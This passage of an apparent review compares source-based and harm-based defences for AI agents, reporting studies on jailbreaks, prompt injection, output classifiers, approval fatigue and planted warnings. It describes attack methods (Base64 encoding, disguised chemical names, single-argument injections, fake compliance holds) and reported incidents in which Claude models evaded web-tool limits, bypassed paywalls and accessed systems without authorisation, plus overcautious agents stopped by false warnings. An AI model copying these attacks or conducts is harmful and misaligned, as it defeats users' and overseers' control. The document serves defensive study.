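| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The binding check raised the safety scores of all four models. Qwen's score rose by more than eight points, and it completed almost as much work as before. GLM's rose by ten points, but its completion score fell by eight. When other models made the predictions for Qwen, its safety score rose by only three or four points.

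The predictor's advice had little effect on safety, and two models' safety scores fell. The agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of digital tasks. They usually changed their next action, but the change corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time. Some agents took a prediction of zero risk as confirming what they already planned to do.

In the household tasks, the binding check clearly helped only Gemini, whose rate of completing a task with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. GLM's rate fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and the other two models' rates hardly changed. Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted its optional predictor in these tasks, yet its rate was 27.5% without the predictor and 22.0% with it available, so differences smaller than that are weak evidence of an effect.

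The binding check used 850,000 tokens per digital task, about six times the 135,000 used without a predictor. On household tasks, it used about three times as many as without one.

### Missed risks and corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Each predicted whether the proposed action was risky and whether later actions in the run would be, up to five actions ahead in the digital tasks and two in the household ones. Many predictors were accurate overall but had poor recall, the share of risky actions they caught. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

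For several models, recall fell sharply when the harm came after the current action. Predicting later harm is difficult because the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do next and what would follow. One model built to simulate agents' environments kept fairly steady recall. But the main argument for prediction is that it catches delayed harm, which these predictors were often worst at detecting.

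In the last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately damaged the predictions. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that agents can become safer without using a prediction's content. That is true of the explanation, but four of the five kinds of damage, including this one, left the predictor's judgement of risky or safe intact, so the gate could still block the right actions. The agent had less help finding an alternative, which probably explains why it finished less work.

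The fifth kind reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked safe actions and allowed harmful ones. Qwen's safety score rose again, to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Since most actions are safe, a reversed gate stops most of the agent's work, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. These high safety scores are therefore not evidence that the gate predicted harm well.

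Zhao and colleagues also replaced the prediction with the real result of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's score of 84.7 was about the same as with ordinary predictions.

An agent can still fail when its predictor forecasts the next state well enough to find a danger but underestimates how severe it is. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip, but the strip had no switch the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor noted the same hazard but rated the risk at 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

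### Harm that depends on facts elsewhere

A harm is visible if the action and its surroundings are enough to recognise the danger, as with putting water near a live power strip or deleting a disk full of files. With a context-dependent harm, the same action could be harmless or damaging, depending on facts that appear in neither the action nor its immediate result. For example, whether a payment is theft depends on whose account receives it.

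The line between them isn't sharp. A user who is about to sell an old laptop may want the agent to wipe its disk. But wiping a disk is damaging in most situations an agent will meet, so it makes sense for the agent to stop and ask unless the user has clearly requested it. Payments, emails and calendar changes are mostly harmless, and an agent that stopped to ask about every one would be useless.

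Many agent mistakes are of the second kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. If the user knows two people called Anna, even a perfect prediction of the next state will show a sent email whether the agent writes to the right one or the wrong one.

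Attackers can exploit this. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes how to generate injections that stay as close as possible to the user's task. If the agent's next legitimate call would change something, the attack keeps the same tool and alters only one argument, chosen to do real damage. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "Correction" entry changes the total, so the agent uses the right tool and pays the right person but sends the wrong amount.

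One run in Zhao and colleagues' study failed in a similar way without an attacker. An agent consulted its predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no violation, partly because the report contained no social security numbers, birth dates or phone numbers. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. The report's text looked harmless, but the breach concerned what the agent was allowed to use.

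### What the false invoice adds

An impact estimate for case B shows which parts depend on such facts.

| | Genuine invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | $2,400 leaves the user's account | $2,400 leaves the user's account |
| Severity | None, because the user owed the money | The user loses $2,400 and still owes it |
| Reversibility | Hard to reverse | Hard to reverse |
| Later steps | The supplier marks the invoice as paid | The supplier asks for payment weeks later |

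The agent can predict the next state and the reversibility from the payment itself. The other two depend on who owns the account, which simulation can't reveal. The agent can only look for evidence of ownership, and the best evidence is usually where the account number came from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a business receives 1,000 invoices by email for $2,400 each, and five are false. All five list an account number the business has never paid before, but 20 of the genuine ones do too, because suppliers sometimes change banks. Ignoring the number's history, the chance of theft is 5 in 1,000 and the expected loss is $12, which few people would interrupt a payment for. If the number is new and appears only in the email, the chance is 5 in 25 and the expected loss is $480. If it matches the account the business paid last month, the chance is zero in this example. The predicted action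 is the same in each case, but its expected harm changes by hundreds of dollars depending on where the account number came from.

So the agent needs a record of where each account number came from, and it has to use that record when it estimates the harm. OpenAI's check on links similarly relies on an index of known addresses.

A harm rule therefore only partly avoids the problem of new routes. An agent can recognise that wiping a disk does damage without knowing how the order arrived, but in case B its estimate of the harm depends on a record that a poisoned memory could corrupt.

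## What follows when no untrusted source is involved?

A record of where an account number came from can expose the false invoice in case B. In case C, the user asks for the fraudulent payment, so the same record would show only that the request came from the person entitled to make it. Training on IH-Challenge can help a model obey a developer's ban on fraud, but the model still has to recognise the fraud. An agent can also overreach when nobody wants harm, for example by using more authority than its task needs.

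### Harm in familiar and unfamiliar forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with the first two aims. The attacker might tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, because refusals rarely follow such phrases in its training text. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but with only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!".

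The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, matters more for harm rules. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model first learns from, so the model can understand requests in forms that safety training never included. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests in plain English, but with 34% when the requests and answers were in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% in Base64, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the text.

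The requests were equally harmful in both forms, so a model that judged the harm itself should have refused both. GPT-4 seems to have learned what harmful requests usually look like, much as some source-trained models learned what injections look like. Wei and colleagues could only infer this from the models' behaviour, since they had no access to the training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds support with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

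Training a model on known attacks doesn't necessarily protect it from others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such attacks, and it even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 methods that Wei and colleagues tried got the model to answer. They conclude that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For instance, a filter that can't read Base64 can't tell that a Base64 message is dangerous.

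### Classifiers that read the answer

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer has to contain the harmful information in some form the attacker can use. This is the main reason to expect judging outputs to generalise better than judging inputs. Circuit breakers and safe-completions both apply the idea inside the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied it outside the model in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate examples of each. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples for variety. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

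The team invited 405 people to look for a single method that would make an early version answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too cautious for real use.

A later version covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreak techniques they had left out of the training data, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. This is encouraging evidence against mismatched generalisation. In their earlier experiments, training the model itself on successful attacks had not generalised well, for example from ordinary text to code.

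Output classifiers performed better on these unfamiliar attacks. Input classifiers did worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, though the gap narrowed as the classifiers got larger. Input classifiers are still valuable. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier came last and had little left to catch, so these figures don't show which classifier would do better alone.

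Attackers then learned to disguise the outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model replaces the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the reply looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Other attacks scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long, ordinary-looking prompt. To counter these attacks, the paper introduces an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. To save money, later versions run a cheaper check first and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the cheaper check uses the model's internal representations.

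The table shows how many serious jailbreaks human testers found in each system. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 |
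| Final version | 1 | 198,000 |

At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so finding two could easily be luck. The results for the three newer systems combined are stronger evidence of improvement, because testers found eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. The comparison is rough, because the team changed the questions and the bounties between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme also found methods that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

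Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, which is that they can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. That gap suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

Judging the output therefore seems to generalise better than judging the input, but only when the output can be understood without the input. An agent's actions often can't be understood that way. In case C, the transfer looks normal on its own, and only the user's request might reveal that the invoice is made up. A classifier for payments would need to read both the request and the transfer. Anthropic tested these classifiers on chat about weapons, where it is much easier to list what is forbidden than it is for payments.

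### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each one. Some attacks used a language model to write and refine the text, some trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and some came from a competition with over 500 people. The table groups the defences by what each one checks, rather than by technique as the paper does, and gives success rates for the automated attacks.

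| What the defence checks | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Source | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Source | StruQ | 100% |
| Source | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Harm | RPO | 98% |
| Harm | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Whether text looks like an attack | Protect AI | 90% |
| Whether text looks like an attack | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Whether text looks like an attack | Model Armor | 90% |
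| Whether text looks like an attack | PIGuard | 71% |
| Whether text changes a model's behaviour | MELON | 89% |
| Whether text changes a model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. RPO adds optimised wording to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which isn't quite a success rate.

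Every defence based on source or harm failed at least 95% of the time, so neither kind held up better. But this comparison is weak. Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures aren't comparable across defences, because the tests and models differed. Only two of the twelve defences judge harm, and both protect chat models from giving harmful answers. None of the twelve predicts what a tool call would do, so the results are weak evidence about guards such as Vanguard or SafePred.

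The underlying model also made a large difference. Without defenses, the search attack succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting reduced the rate to 99% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5 Mini.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other defences that plan first, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the test scenarios.

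Defences have improved since then. The paper's main lesson for training was that models learn very little from a fixed set of weak attacks. SecPO trains on much stronger attacks and resists most attacks of the same kind. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers is a similar improvement in harm-based defences. Both methods still fail sometimes, and each covers only one of the two kinds of attack.

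### Training for the same behaviour with and without the attack

Another approach, consistency training, works on both kinds. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one that an attacker has altered, and trains the model to behave the same way on both.

For a prompt injection, the clean prompt is the user's task with ordinary data, and the altered one adds the attacker's instruction. For a jailbreak, the clean prompt is a plainly harmful request, and the altered one disguises it. Consistency training teaches the model to ignore the attacker's instruction in the first case and to see through the disguise in the second. It addresses mismatched generalisation by teaching the model to treat an unfamiliar form of a request like the familiar one. But it can only extend caution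 the model already has. If the original model would help with the plain version of case C, consistency training would teach it to help with the disguised version too.

The researchers compared two ways to do this. Output consistency training runs the original model on the clean prompt, then trains the new model to give the same reasoning and answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training compares the models' internal representations instead:

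loss = Σ ‖h_new(altered) − h_old(clean)‖²

Here h is the representation of a token at one layer. The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so the training acts on the model's state just before it begins to answer. This training doesn't need a sample answer, which saves a lot of work with models that write thousands of words of reasoning. Both methods also train on harmless prompts to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

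Shah and colleagues tested both methods on five small reasoning models. Against fixed attacks, the two often did about equally well. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. Attackers trained this way succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. For jailbreaks, activation training with only about 100 harmful requests per model brought the attackers' success rate close to zero on three of the five models. Output training was much less reliable.

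The results for prompt injection were more mixed. On gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. But the trained attacker succeeded more often against output training (57.4%) than against activation training (37.0%). Neither method protected Google's Gemma 4 E4B from the trained attacker. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, output training gave better protection but badly damaged the model's performance on clean tasks.

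Activation training also helped when the researchers replaced a model's private reasoning with an undefended model's reasoning for complying. The model with activation training could still refuse, whereas the one with output training could go on to answer. This is relevant to the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues used, although they put theirs in the prompt.

The evidence for agents is thin. The injection tests involved one message and no tools, and the trained attacker only had to make the model print "Hacked". That same simple goal made earlier defences look better than they were. The injection and jailbreak results also come from separately trained versions of the model, so nobody yet knows whether one model can learn both defences.

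### Using more authority than the task needs

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay one supplier, and the agent has one tool that pays a single invoice and another that pays all outstanding invoices. The second tool may need less information, which would make it the easier choice.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Li and Zhao cite as evidence of overreach, tested for this with ten models and simulated tools for email, online shopping and files. In the first test, a model had to choose a skill, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job. In the second, it received a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within the skill's written limits. Broader options were always available, and the prompts didn't show how much authority each option carried.

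In the first test, between 35.5% and 52.7% of choices failed, nearly all because the skill was broader than necessary. In the second, the failure rate depended heavily on the kind of request.

| Request in the tool test | Failure rate across the ten models |
|---|---|
| The narrowest tools are easy to identify | 4.5% to 50.9% |
| The request mentions several targets | 12.2% to 68.0% |
| The request is close to the skill's limit | 71.1% to 96.0% |
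| A broader tool needs less information | 75.0% to 97.8% |

These rates probably overstate the danger. The scoring counts an answer as a failure if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even one with no more authority than the right tool. It also counts unusable answers as failures, and these made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's responses in the tool test. The models only named the tools they would use and didn't run them, so they did no damage.

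Li and Zhao cite the study's finding that models got both stages right less than 15% of the time. That figure comes from multiplying the shares of exactly correct answers in the two tests, which gives 54.8% × 26.1% = 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model. But about a quarter of its answers in the tool test were wrong because they included too few tools, which is the opposite of overreach.

The results also fit badly with Li and Zhao's view that models overreach because they can't see the limits of their authority. In the tool test, the models had the skill's full instructions, including what the skill did and did not allow, but often went beyond them. This supports enforcing limits outside the model, as Li and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that training couldn't help.

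Neither rule handles this kind of failure well. A source rule has nothing to reject, and a harm rule may allow the broader tool, since paying all outstanding invoices does no harm if there is only one. A developer can prevent the problem more simply by giving the agent only the tool that pays a single invoice.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also overreached outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it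 has found had minimal real-world impact.

The source rule has a gap when data is restricted, because an agent that ignored everything outsiders said might also ignore a "subscribers only" notice. A website's owner has the right to decide who may use the site, and the user can't give the agent permission on the owner's behalf. A sensible source rule would therefore let outsiders restrict what the agent does with their property, but not give it new tasks.

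The shortened links show a problem for checks outside the model, which usually have to stop an outsider who has misled the agent. Here the agent itself looked for a way past the check, and it could try different approaches as an adaptive attacker would.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than some earlier ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

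A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In all of these security tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, so the rate is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

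A harm rule should apply here, because breaking into a stranger's computer does damage no matter who set the task. But the rule works only if the agent knows the computer is real, and in the four earlier incidents the agent had been told it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security, the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion. An agent that does this can underestimate the harm of an action it already favors, so a separate model or a fixed rule should judge the harm.

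## What does each rule cost on ordinary work?

A check that stops bad actions will also stop some that the user wanted. Source rules tend to do this when the user wants the agent to act on something it reads, and harm rules when the user wants something drastic done, such as deleting a database.

### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

An agent that ignores every outside instruction fails when a user asks it to work through a to-do list in a shared file or follow the setup steps in a README, because following those instructions is the whole task. It also fails in Case D, a milder version in which the supplier asks for an order number.

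Most tests hardly measure this loss of usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads. On the rest, a defence can score well by keeping the agent to its first plan. Chen and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks after SecPO training, but their definition of the problem leaves out cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data.

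Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that don't allow this shortcut, covering shopping, GitHub projects and daily life. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. They placed attacks only where a stranger could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising banner. All but the last two rows of the table show results for GPT-4o.

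| Defence | Usefulness, no attack | Usefulness, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
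| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard 2 did well when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the task needed. Progent had difficulty setting the right permissions for so many tools. DRIFT, which makes a plan first but can revise it, cut GPT-4o's usefulness by nearly half.

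CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues blame its fixed plan, but that may not be the full explanation. *AutoDojo* (2026) classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, and CaMeL failed those too. The paper also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one way to resolve doubtful cases.

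Source training did much better, despite the first-step failures that Li and Zhao found in earlier methods. Surprisingly, Meta-SecAlign teaches a model to ignore instructions in data, yet it helped with tasks that depend on them. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar gain on AgentDojo mostly to Llama writing fewer malformed tool calls after the training. The model may also have learned the source rule only partly. If it still follows some outside instructions, it could be both useful and easy to attack. The attacks in AgentDyn all used one well-known template, and stronger attacks still beat Meta-SecAlign most of the time.

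### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, tries to avoid this cost. It lets outside text inform the agent's actions but blocks actions that happen only because the text demanded them. For each step, it does the following:

1. The agent reads everything as usual and proposes a tool call.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says so. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
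3. The agent receives the same history with the rewritten text and proposes a call again.
4. If the same call appears, it runs. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, the software blocks the call.

On AgentDojo, no fixed attack succeeded against any of the four models tested. When there was no attack, usefulness rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Runs took about three times as long. In tests of 61 cases per model, adaptive attackers with 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a website that seemed to offer more information for the user's task.

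Usefulness fell more on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. Llama's usefulness fell by roughly 20% on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls. He and colleagues also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as a to-do list in a file. The results therefore leave out the source rule's most typical false alarm.

In case D, AttriGuard would probably allow the payment with the order number, because the rewriting keeps the number as a fact. It would probably keep the false account number in case B too.

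*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem with causal tests. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The agent couldn't have made the payment without the tool's output, so that output helped cause it, even though it only supplied a detail of a payment the user had chosen to make.

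To measure the effect, they built 24 cases in which the agent takes the same authorised action with the same details. The only change is whether the user types one of the details or a legitimate tool returns it. They scored each action with a reconstruction of CausalArmor, another causal defence. It removes the user's request and the outside text in turn, and measures how much less likely each removal makes the action:

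score = support from the user's request − support from outside text

The lower the score, the more a case looks like an attack. Moving the detail from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both a Llama and a Gemma model. With a cut-off of zero, this harmless change turned an approval into an alarm in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

Unauthorised actions, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, scored even lower than the harmless change. With Llama, though, this further drop averaged 0.53, compared with 1.18 for the harmless change itself. A cut-off that avoided every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

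Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard repeatedly on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When there was no attack, it allowed every run, so the blocking of authorised actions probably depends on the agent also reading text that conflicts with the user's request.

In complete runs of 14 other tasks with conflicting text, AttriGuard cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a false alarm can make the whole task fail.

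### When the drastic action is the task

A harm rule is less likely to interfere when a tool looks up an account number, but it may stop the agent from making the payment. Users ask agents to delete old files, publish pages and pay bills, which all have large effects that the user wants.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The released version also reads the user's messages. It doesn't read tool outputs, because planted text in them could influence it. It also doesn't read the agent's own explanations, because they could persuade it to approve an action it should block. The classifier judges harm, but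 a source rule determines which text it reads.

Even an accurate gate can raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is an attack, and that a gate catches 80% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of normal actions. A million actions would include 100 attacks, of which the gate would catch 80. It would also stop about 10,000 normal actions, or 125 for every attack caught. In general,

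false alarms per attack caught = f × (1 − b) / (r × b)

where b is the share of actions that are attacks, r is the share of attacks the gate catches and f is the share of normal actions it wrongly stops. Catching every attack would only reduce the ratio from 125 to 100. Halving f would reduce it to about 62, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms per attack caught should work mainly on f.

The same arithmetic applies to a source rule, but better evidence about sources can reduce f. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, five of them false, asking the user to confirm every payment would produce 199 needless questions for each theft caught. Asking only about new account numbers would catch the same five thefts with four needless questions for each.

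### Approval fatigue

The number of needless questions matters because people stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

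Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A system that learns permissions from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

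Users who switch off approval prompts also lose the protection they provide. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run without approval, which lets an agent do almost anything.

### Classifiers that approve actions

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter stops. Anthropic published these error rates:

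| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks an ordinary action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses an action beyond what the user wanted (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses an attempt to leak data (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the gate in the earlier example would raise 50 false alarms per attack caught instead of 125. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

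In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. More training on harm would not fix this, because the mistake is about how much the user had authorised.

A false alarm is also less of a problem if it doesn't interrupt the user. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

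OpenAI instead reduces the number of actions that need a decision. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits the files it can change and blocks internet access, and a second agent reviews only actions that would exceed those limits. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, in which the reviewer saw 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they would be 0.07% of all actions. However, the reviewer doesn't check actions within the sandbox's limits, so it can't catch harm there.

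On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached and 99.3% of actions in which a prompt injection would have made the agent run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the others because they weren't serious enough to block.

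### Planted warnings

An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings in documents and other text that agents read during legitimate work. A typical warning announced an urgent compliance hold and forbade anyone to publish or send the item. The official records still showed the work was approved, so the agent should have continued.

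The table shows how often a warning made an agent fail a task it had completed without one. Xiao tested 51 tasks, first with the original prompt and then with an added instruction to stop at any sign of risk.

| Model | Original prompt | With the instruction to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Under either prompt, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that had no warnings, so a test that used only these ordinary tasks would not have shown the damage from the extra caution.

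A source check can help agents finish their tasks when a warning is false. In another version, Xiao labelled records with their source and told the agent to check an unverified warning against official records or the document's contents before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, DeepSeek's completion rate rose from 27% with the cautious prompt to 100%, GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%, and Gemini's from 13% to 100%.

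Much of that recovery may come from removing the instruction to be cautious. With the original prompt, the three models completed 80%, 67% and 100% of these tasks, so the source check added at most three tasks per model. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse with the source check than with the original prompt.

Forging the source label made little difference on the document tasks, because agents could still check the official records. When Xiao altered those records too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, as they should when the official record shows a hold.

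Agents can't safely ignore every warning from an untrusted source, though. Suppose a stranger emails the agent in case B to say that the supplier's bank details are false. The stranger has no authority to stop the payment, but the warning is true. A source rule that ignores the email lets the thief get paid, while a harm rule that obeys every such email lets anyone block an honest supplier's payment. The agent should instead respond to the warning by checking the account number against a record the stranger can't change.
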